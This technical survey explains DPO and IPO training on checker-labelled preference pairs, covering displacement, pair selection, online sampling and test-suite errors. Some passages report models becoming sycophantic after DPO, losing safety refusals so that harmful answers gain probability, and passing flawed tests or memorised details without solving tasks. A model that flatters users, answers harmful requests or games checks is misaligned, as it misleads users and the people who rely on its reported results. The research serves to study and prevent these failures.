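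### Labels that never disagree

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the labels on a pair favour the first output. The average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-q$. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, so the fitted preference probability $\sigma(m)$ equals $q$ and the margin settles at $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If 80% of people prefer the first output, the best margin is 1.39, and a wider one increases the loss.

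With a label that never varies, $q$ is 1 and the derivative is $\sigma(m)-1$, which is negative for every finite margin. The loss therefore falls whenever the margin grows, and the fitted probability tends to 1. A larger $\beta$ slows this down but cannot stop it. By the definition of the margin,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\; e^{-m/\beta}$$

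so the rejected output's share tends to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the penalty for drifting from the reference model becomes weaker as preferences become more certain. They add that the older pipeline suffers less from this, because in practice its reward model never learns the infinite scores that would fit such labels exactly.

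Human data can have the same problem. A pair that would split people 80 to 20 looks unanimous if only one person has labelled it. More human labels would reveal the disagreement, but running the same tests again returns the same verdict. Measured speed is an exception, since repeated timings can disagree about which of two similar programs is faster.

A wrong program should end up with a probability near zero. The unlimited push does more harm when the rejected output is nearly as good as the chosen one, as with moves A and B. In practice, the push is weaker than the formula suggests, because a pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. This kind of overfitting is therefore mainly a risk when training for a long time on the same pairs.

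### IPO's fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a solution. They showed that DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds of winning a comparison, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which are infinite when $q$ is 1. IPO maximizes the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for drifting keeps its force. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

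where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The target $1/(2\tau)$ comes from counting each comparison in both orders. Write $h$ for $\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)$. With the winner first, the method aims for a difference of $1/\tau$, and with the loser first it aims for 0. The sum $(h-1/\tau)^2+h^2$ is smallest halfway between the two, at $h = 1/(2\tau)$.

With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected one's should grow to $e^5$, or about 148, times its value in the reference model. Any further growth increases the loss. If these were the only two possible outputs and started out equally probable, IPO would settle at a probability of 99.3% for the chosen one, while DPO would keep moving it towards 100%.

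IPO does not restore the size of the gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that it sets the same target for every pair, whether the preferred output gains 15 centipawns or avoids a blunder. The target is also relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that it must be large enough to overcome that model's existing preference. If the reference model considers the rejected output 3,000 times more probable, a perfect fit with $\tau = 0.1$ still leaves it about 20 times more probable. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO only on small illustrative problems, so their experiments provide little evidence about language models.

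### When both outputs lose probability

DPO and IPO both constrain the difference between two outputs, not the probability of either. An invented example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows why this matters. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 25% of the time, and the chosen and rejected programs each have a probability of 20%. Training could end in either of two ways:

| | Before | Intended result | Displacement |
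|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen program (correct) | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Rejected program (incorrect) | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Other correct programs | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Other incorrect programs | 55% | 51% | 82% |
| **All correct programs** | **25%** | **45%** | **17%** |
| **DPO loss** | **0.69** | **0.58** | **0.58** |

In both results, the chosen program ends up ten times as probable as the rejected one, so the margin is 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23 in each and the loss falls equally. But in the last column, both programs are less probable than before, and the model solves the problem less often.

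*Rethinking DPO* (2025) observes that the loss is low when the rejected output's probability is close to zero, whatever happens to the chosen output's probability. This is why the loss can keep falling this way. A probability can also fall by any factor but can rise only to 100%, so an output that starts at 20% can become at most five times more probable.

The damage depends on where the lost probability goes. In the table it spreads over the other programs in proportion to their earlier probabilities, and most of those programs are wrong. If the task were to write a friendly email, the same shift would do little harm because most of the alternatives would be acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a worse possibility from earlier research, a "squeezing effect" in which the probability moves to the output that was already most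 likely. On a hard problem, that output may be a common mistake.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and links this to the small number of correct responses. However, DPO raised most of the coding scores in the studies by Miao and colleagues and in *PLUM*. Displacement could still help explain the unusually long tactics that ReProver generated after offline DPO.

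### Why similar outputs cause displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues traced displacement to how a model represents text. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and it has another list for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and a higher score gives the token a higher probability.

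When the chosen and rejected outputs are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Anything the two tokens share cancels out, and a third token may fit the remaining direction better than the chosen one does. Suppose the lists have only two numbers:

| Token | List | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 0 |
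| Never (rejected) | (−3, −1) | −5 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +4 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). Moving in that direction lowers the score of "Never", raises the score of "Yes" and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. If "Yes" starts out more probable than "Never", or almost as probable, the probability of "No" falls.

Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each output was a single token. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". IPO gave similar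 results.

For longer outputs, they derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen output and $S_l$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Two identical outputs score 0, while two outputs whose embedding sums have little in common score far below 0. The theory simplifies training by treating the embeddings as freely adjustable, but experiments supported its prediction. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, and the chosen outputs' log-probability fell more in the groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict displacement.

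Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected output, because almost all the embeddings in these models point in broadly similar directions and each extra token adds to the product. Long failed attempts could therefore make displacement worse, even if they are very different from the chosen output.

The largest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" tried to make models refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or not, with a reward model to break ties. DPO then lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and probability shifted to harmful answers.

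A pass-or-fail checker would have discarded those pairs, because both responses would have passed. A chess engine or a timer can rank two good outputs, so the pairs it labels can have the same problem. Pairs of fast and slow programs need particular care, because the rejected program is also correct.

### Remedies for displacement

The most direct remedy adds a term for the chosen output's probability, as CodeDPO did:

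$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the programming example, displacement lowers the DPO loss by 0.11 but halves the chosen program's probability, which raises the added term by 0.69$\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.16, displacement no longer lowers the total loss. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a term of this kind largely kept the chosen outputs from losing probability, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

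Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than the added term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs would be expensive if people had labelled them. When a program does the labelling, the builder can replace the discarded pairs by sampling and labelling more outputs, which takes more computing time.

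*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the push against the rejected output by multiplying $\Delta(y_l)$ in the loss by a number between 0 and 1. With 0.5, the margin in the programming example is 0.15 for the intended result and 0.08 for displacement, so the intended result has the lower loss. The paper reports that for 71.4% of the test pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of general questions with labels from GPT-4, a training step that lowers the probability of the rejected answer also tends to lower that of the chosen one. A weaker push keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling as much but narrows the margin, so the paper recommends a number close to 1. With such a number, DPO-Shift can score higher than DPO on a conversation benchmark.

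One UltraFeedback pair had "Female." as both the chosen and the rejected answer, which a consistent checker could not produce. A related loss, SquaredPO, also showed less displacement than DPO in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026).

The tests of filtering and DPO-Shift used labels from other models, so they are only indirect evidence about engine and checker labels. A new loss also may not help much. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for the number of tests. Lambert likewise considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

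### Best against worst, random pairs and near misses

Suppose a model writes eight programs, and they pass 10, 10, 9, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0 of ten tests. The builder can choose pairs in several ways:

| Selection rule | Tests passed | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 10 and 0 | The label is very likely to be right | The model may already avoid the rejected program's mistakes |
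| Random correct against random incorrect | 10 and any number from 0 to 9 | The pairs reflect the model's usual mistakes | Many pairs differ in ways unrelated to the mistake |
| Near miss | 10 and 9 | The pair can isolate one mistake | Similar outputs can cause displacement |

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) helps to show what each rule does. It finds that, in one training step, an output becomes more probable if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts, and less probable if it wins a smaller share. The step does not directly change the probability of an output that appears in no pair. This result ignores the effect of one output on another. When the researchers trained on many pairs at once, many chosen outputs lost probability, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning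 between responses.

In the example of the three chess moves, the choice of pairs changes what the model learns about B, even though the engine's values stay the same. If the builder keeps all three pairs, B beats C and loses to A. It wins half its comparisons, as the untrained model predicts, so at first it gets no net push. If the builder pairs only A and C, the best and worst moves, B gets no push because it doesn't appear. If the builder drops only the near-tie between A and B, B wins its one remaining comparison and becomes more probable along with A.

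What Lambert calls Delta Learning is the theory that the contrast between the two outputs matters more than which models wrote them, which gives some support to using pairs with large differences. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. Earlier practice, such as that used for Tülu 3, emphasized including some outputs from the model being trained. Miao and colleagues' results with swapped pairs favour the earlier practice, at least for code.

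Using the worst outputs as rejected responses does not always help. Programs that failed to run added little in *PLUM*, but in *OptProver*, training the prover to reject plausible tactics that did not help complete the proof improved it. DPO's loss gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the model keeps learning for longer from rejected responses that are harder to tell from the chosen ones.

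But the two outputs in a hard pair don't have to be worded similarly, and ordinary DPO produced no average gain on Wu and colleagues' near-identical pairs. For ordinary DPO, the most promising rejected output is therefore probably a program that makes a plausible mistake and is written quite differently from the chosen one. None of these studies tested all three rules on the same outputs. Until a study does, random pairing of correct and incorrect outputs is a reasonable default.

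Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study the same choice for human labels in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* Because generating responses is cheap, they generate many and pay people to compare only the pairs that give the most information about the parts of the model that affect its final performance. In tests on film reviews and dialogue, this method made better use of a limited number of labels than common selection rules did.

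The method does not transfer directly to program-made labels. It assumes noisy Bradley-Terry choices, where a label gives the most information about the difference in score when the outcome is most uncertain. The information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first output wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one output wins 90% of the time. With a checker, there is no such probability to estimate. A checker can also label every output in a large pool, so the builder chooses which pairs to train on after seeing the labels, rather than which pairs to label.

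### Prompts that yield no pair

Amini and colleagues add a pair to the training data only if its two outputs have different rewards. With a pass-or-fail checker, this excludes any prompt whose outputs all pass or all fail.

If the model passes with probability $p$ and writes $K$ independent outputs, the chance of getting at least one pair is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

and the average number of possible pairs is $K(K-1)\,p(1-p)$. The formulas treat passing and failing symmetrically:

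| Pass rate | Chance of a pair with 8 outputs | Chance of a pair with 64 outputs | Average number of pairs with 8 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% | 0.6 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | 14 |

Keeping every possible pair gives the most influence to problems that the model solves about half the time, because they produce the most pairs. Keeping only one pair per problem spreads that influence more evenly.

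When every output passes, there is no mistake to correct, though the builder could still rank the programs by measured speed. When every output fails, losing the data is more serious, because these are the problems the model most needs to learn. Sampling more outputs helps only if the model occasionally succeeds. If it never does, the builder can add a correct solution from elsewhere, as Rajaee and colleagues did when the model's proposals did not include the human's tactic. That solution may differ from the model's attempts in style as well as correctness, and DPO trains on both differences.

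Another option is to rank the failures by the number of tests they pass. This produces a pair, but the chosen program is still wrong, and a program that passes more tests is not always closer to a solution. On a yes-or-no task, for example, a program that always answers "no" can pass most of the tests.

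## Fixed pairs, freshly sampled pairs, and transfer to tasks no checker covers

The pairs a prompt can yield depend on the model that writes the outputs, which changes during training. In offline training, every pair comes from the model as it was at the start. When a program is the labeller, labelling new pairs takes only computing time, so the builder can replace the pairs as the model changes. In one of the studies below, a program checked about 900,000 solutions over four rounds of training, far more than a team of contractors could label between rounds.

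### Why old pairs lose their value

In the earlier example of displacement, the rejected program ended at a probability of 1% and the other incorrect programs at a combined 82%. If the builder keeps the original pair, DPO keeps lowering the probability of a program that the model has almost stopped writing, and the pair's weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.44. No pair lowers the probability of the other incorrect programs, which now account for nearly all of the model's mistakes.

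Suppose the model writes eight new programs at this point. About seven will be wrong, nearly all of them from the group that the old pair did not include, and they will fail the tests and be labelled as rejected outputs. Training on new samples can therefore correct errors that earlier training has made more common.

A reward model can also label new outputs at little expense, but its scores may become less reliable as the language model's outputs grow less like those that people judged. An answer checker or test suite applies the same check to every output, however much the language model has changed.

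### Four rounds of DPO on checked answers

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat in rounds. Their main data were the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model wrote 30 worked solutions to each problem.
2. A program compared the final answers with the known ones.
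3. The researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, making ten pairs per problem.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO and the added term for the chosen output's probability. The previous round's model was both the starting point and the reference model.

| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
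| Standard DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% |
| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

Doubling the number of pairs from the original model added 1.7 points, while a second round with new pairs added 4.9. This suggests that new pairs help more than extra pairs from the original model. However, the second round also updated the reference model, which let the model move further from where it began, so the new pairs may not account for the whole difference.

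The added term mattered even more than the extra rounds. Under standard DPO, the correct solutions lost probability, and the term prevented this. Supervised fine-tuning used only correct solutions, but it raised the probability of the incorrect ones almost as much, which may be why it gained less.

Each round helped less than the one before, and the fourth added only half a point. Pang and colleagues used the same problems in every round, and a model that gets most of them right produces few mistakes to learn from. For ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. To try to get more mistakes in later rounds, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely.

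A guess on ARC-Challenge is right about a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions must have reached the answer by luck. Accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, three rounds raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%, while standard DPO left it at 12.4%.

### How often do the pairs need replacing?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often new pairs replaced old ones. They trained one copy of the model, generated outputs with a second copy, and updated the second copy with the trained weights every $s$ steps. Online training has $s = 1$, semi-online training has a larger $s$, and offline training never updates the second copy.

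They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. They removed proofs, which an answer checker cannot mark, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without useful reasoning, leaving about 261,000 problems. The checker, Math-Verify, recognizes different forms of the same answer, such as 2/4 and 0.5. For each problem, the researchers paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, skipping problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. In their later runs on mixed data, they skipped about half the mathematics problems in each batch for this reason.

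They compared DPO with GRPO, which used eight responses per problem:

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and AMC23 comes from a school mathematics contest. Offline DPO got a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH500. The other four methods differ by less than two points, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points, which is too little to tell which is best.

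New outputs may not explain the whole gap between offline and online DPO, because the researchers also updated the reference model in the semi-online and online runs on mathematics, while the offline run kept the original one. A second experiment kept the reference model fixed in every run. It used open-ended requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and labels from a reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language-model judge compares responses, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.4% with offline DPO and to 62.8% with online DPO. New outputs therefore seem to be a major cause of the improvement.

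Semi-online training is easier to parallelise than online training because the writing copy does not change for $s$ steps, so many machines can generate and label all the outputs for that period at once. An interval of 100 steps worked well for mathematics, but it made training on the open-ended requests too unstable, so the researchers used intervals of 5 and 10 steps for those.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to improve the loss. Neither training on every possible pair from a problem's responses nor combining that loss with GRPO's made a substantial difference. The added likelihood term, which was so important in Pang and colleagues' study, did not help in semi-online or online training. The chosen responses had not lost much probability in these runs, so the term had little to correct. New samples may have limited displacement because newly common mistakes became rejected outputs,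 but the two studies also used different models and data.

### Less variety and shorter answers

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and it is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of one. It fell sharply in all the semi-online and online runs on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO. The offline run showed no fall, but the researchers could not have detected one because they measured entropy on the outputs used for training, which in that run came from the original model.

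This loss of variety can make online training less effective. If a model's eight answers to a problem are nearly the same, they will usually all be right or all be wrong, so the model learns nothing from them. The researchers tried adding a reward for high entropy to the training objective, but they had difficulty keeping entropy stable. Entropy fell less on open-ended requests, perhaps because the reward model gives graded scores instead of pass or fail.

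Fresh outputs do not guarantee continued progress either, as the plateau of the chess models trained with GRPO shows.

When the researchers kept the original reference model throughout online DPO on mathematics, responses sometimes became drastically shorter and less accurate. At the start of training, the model's short responses were more often correct than its long ones, so chosen responses tended to be shorter. An unstable run could turn that tendency into a preference for very short answers. Updating the reference model kept training stable, and responses then grew gradually longer. Responses also generally grew longer with the reward model's labels, partly because the reward model gave long answers higher scores.

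### DPO and PPO on programming problems

An earlier comparison on code, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), was much less favourable to DPO. It tested DPO against proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO developed. The labels came from tests on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. DPO on fixed pairs scored 0.0% on CodeContests. Iterative DPO, which makes new pairs between rounds, scored below supervised fine-tuning, while PPO outperformed both kinds of DPO. The researchers attribute DPO's weakness partly to the model's outputs moving away from those in the pairs.

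This explanation fits the results on mathematics, but not the failure of iterative DPO even with new pairs. Problem difficulty may be part of the reason. CodeContests consists of competition problems, for which a model rarely writes a correct program, while the offline DPO runs in *PLUM* and by Miao and colleagues mostly improved scores on easier benchmarks. Training settings may also matter. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs collapse suddenly, and they reduced the problem by changing a small constant in the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. A score of exactly zero looks more like this kind of collapse than a limit on what a model could learn from the labels.

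Their later result shows that DPO can match a reinforcement learning method when its pairs are recent and its settings are stable. They did not test competition programming, so the result may not hold there.

### From checked mathematics to open-ended requests

Most requests to a language model have no answer that a program can check. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether training on checked mathematics also improves answers to such requests. They used online DPO to train the same starting model on mathematics, on open-ended requests, or on both. For each open-ended request, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair.

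AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two open-ended benchmarks, used GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Open-ended only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Open-ended, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
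| Mathematics, then open-ended | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the open-ended scores by 4.2 and 7.1 points, compared with 30.8 and 22.6 points for training on open-ended requests. The researchers conclude that there is no transfer, which is slightly too strong because the confidence intervals for the Arena-Hard scores before and after training do not overlap. But both benchmarks include some questions about mathematics and code, so a model that had improved only at mathematics would still score higher. Scoring each kind of question separately would show whether this explains the gain.

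In the other direction, training on open-ended requests, with labels from a reward model that did not measure mathematical skill, lowered the MATH500 score by 12.4 points. A model that had first been trained on checked mathematics lost more than it had gained from that training.

Training on mathematics and open-ended requests together improved all four scores over the starting model. The mathematics scores were about as good as those from training on mathematics alone, and the open-ended scores were somewhat higher than those from training on open-ended requests alone. The joint run used 50,000 open-ended requests and the open-ended run used only 1,000, so the higher open-ended scores may come from the extra requests rather than from combining the tasks.

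The model trained first on open-ended requests and then on mathematics provides better evidence that training on checked answers can help with other tasks. The mathematics stage added no open-ended requests, yet the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9 and its Arena-Hard score from 50.4 to 62.3. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the mathematics and code questions in these benchmarks need some training with a checker. The stage also restored much of the mathematical ability the model had lost, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep by its average score on both kinds of task, which would favour versions that had kept their open-ended skills.

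All these results come from one starting model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model scored the answers during training, and GPT-4o judged them during evaluation. No people judged the answers, so the experiment cannot show directly whether users would prefer the jointly trained model.

### Training a verifier instead of a writer

Checked answers can also be used to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. A program needs the known answer or a set of tests to label the training solutions, but the trained verifier can choose among solutions to new problems that have neither.

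In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained separate models to write and verify solutions, using versions of LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the writer produced 16 solutions per problem, and a program checked the final answers or ran tests. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions improved the writer. The researchers added all the solutions to the verifier's data, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and trained the verifier on these pairs with DPO.

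The trained verifier scores each solution by the probability it assigns to the text, without writing a judgement, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With 64 candidates per problem, this approach beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 to 12 on code. Some of those earlier methods had only one attempt at each problem, so part of the advantage comes from having more candidates.

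A fairer comparison is with a version of the same system that generated all 48 solutions per problem in a single round. The three-round version did better, so new outputs helped a verifier too. Later rounds supplied better solutions, along with mistakes that were harder to spot. A fourth round added only 0.3 points on the MBPP programming problems.

Hosseini and colleagues also had the verifier solve problems. As DPO continued, it became much better at picking correct solutions to GSM8K problems but soon became worse at writing them. The DPO loss allows this because it constrains only the margin. Getting better at telling good outputs from bad is therefore not enough to show that a model writes better ones.

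The improvement carried over to other problems of the same kind. A system trained on GSM8K did better on a set of easy MATH problems, and one trained on MBPP did better on HumanEval. Both tests used tasks with checkable answers.

### How recent open models combine DPO and checkers

Several open models of the past two years use both DPO and reinforcement learning, but their developers divide the work in different ways. The stages below follow pre-training:

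| Model | Stages |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with checkers |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with checkers and other rewards |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
| Mellum 2 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checkers |

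OLMo 2 follows the recipe of Tülu 3, an earlier open model. Its final training stage replaces the reward model of older methods with a fixed rule that verifies the output, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Apertus instead puts DPO after reinforcement learning, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Mellum 2 has no DPO stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that a program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose errors could have dominated the training signal.

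Olmo 3 is the best-documented example of dividing the work between DPO and reinforcement learning, and its DPO pairs do not come from checkers. For 125,000 of these pairs, the label records only which of the two Qwen3 models mentioned earlier wrote the response. GPT judged another 125,000, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Both kinds of label can cover any prompt, including those with no checkable answer. Olmo 3 uses checkers in reinforcement learning, where the model produces new outputs throughout training and labels that take little compute are most useful.

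*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made the model worse, so the benefit of DPO came from the contrast with the rejected ones. DPO and reinforcement learning can therefore complement each other, although this result provides little evidence about DPO on pairs labelled by a checker.

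The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkers, does not necessarily undo side effects of the DPO stage. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with whatever view the user expresses, more than doubled after DPO and remained high after the final stage. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems does not penalize agreeing with users about other subjects.

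## When the label is wrong or can be earned without doing the task

A checker can label any number of sampled outputs, but DPO learns from wrong labels as readily as from right ones. A false pass occurs when the checker accepts a bad output, for example because no test covers the case in which a program fails. A false fail occurs when it rejects a good output, for example because a test calls a function by a name not given in the task. A checker can also work perfectly and still measure something narrower than the task, as a compiler does when it checks that a program compiles but not that it solves the problem.

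### How often errors reverse a pair

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's programs are correct, that the tests pass a share $a$ of the wrong programs, and that they fail a share $b$ of the correct ones. The builder draws the chosen program at random from those that passed and the rejected program from those that failed. The chances that each of them is really correct are

$$C_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}, \qquad C_{\text{rejected}} = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

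A reversed pair needs a false pass and a false fail at once. If the errors are independent, its probability is $(1-C_{\text{chosen}})\,C_{\text{rejected}}$. Some invented rates show what follows:

| Programs that are correct | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Pair labelled rightly | Both programs wrong | Both programs correct | Pair reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
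| 50% | 30% | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 49% | 49% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 49% | 0.6% | 49% | 0.6% |

Reversed pairs are rare even with poor tests. Far more often, both programs are wrong or both are correct, so the label carries no information about correctness. On hard problems, where the model is right 10% of the time, half the pairs contain two wrong programs even when the tests classify 90% of programs correctly. In *DSTC*, too, few pairs were reversed and many contained two correct or two wrong programs.

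Pairs in which both programs are wrong or both are correct still do some harm. If both are wrong, training favours the one that passed the tests. Training also makes the model less likely to write a correct program that failed them, perhaps only because its function had the wrong name.

The independence assumption is also optimistic, because errors tend to cluster in badly written tasks. If one task in five has tests no better than a coin toss and the rest have perfect tests, the average error rates are still 10%, as in the first row, but a quarter of the pairs from the bad tasks are reversed. If every task supplies the same number of pairs, 5% of the whole dataset is reversed instead of 1%.

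A check that is too narrow produces the most consistent errors, such as a compiler's bias towards short programs. These errors add up over many pairs instead of partly cancelling as random errors do.

### Audits of test suites

HumanEval gives a rough idea of how many wrong programs an ordinary test suite passes. Before DPO training, CodeQwen1.5 passed the original tests on 136 of the 164 problems and the much larger HumanEval+ suites on 127, according to Miao and colleagues' scores. If the added tests are right, 37 of its programs were wrong and the original tests passed nine of them, a false-pass rate of 24%.

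Larger audits have looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from reported problems in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code, and the hidden tests come mostly from the change that the project's own developers made. Three experts had reviewed each task before the set appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

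- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so many valid solutions failed before any test of their behaviour could run.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the description left out. One task described a single bug, while its tests came from a change that fixed three.
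- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. This is a minimum because nobody re-examined the other 362. The audit measures false fails much better than false passes because it examined tasks that o3 failed, and a task with weak tests looks solved, so it would rarely be among them.

Strict tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included release notes that named a parameter the tests required. In a preference pair, GPT-5.2's program for that task would beat an equally good one from a model that had not seen the notes.

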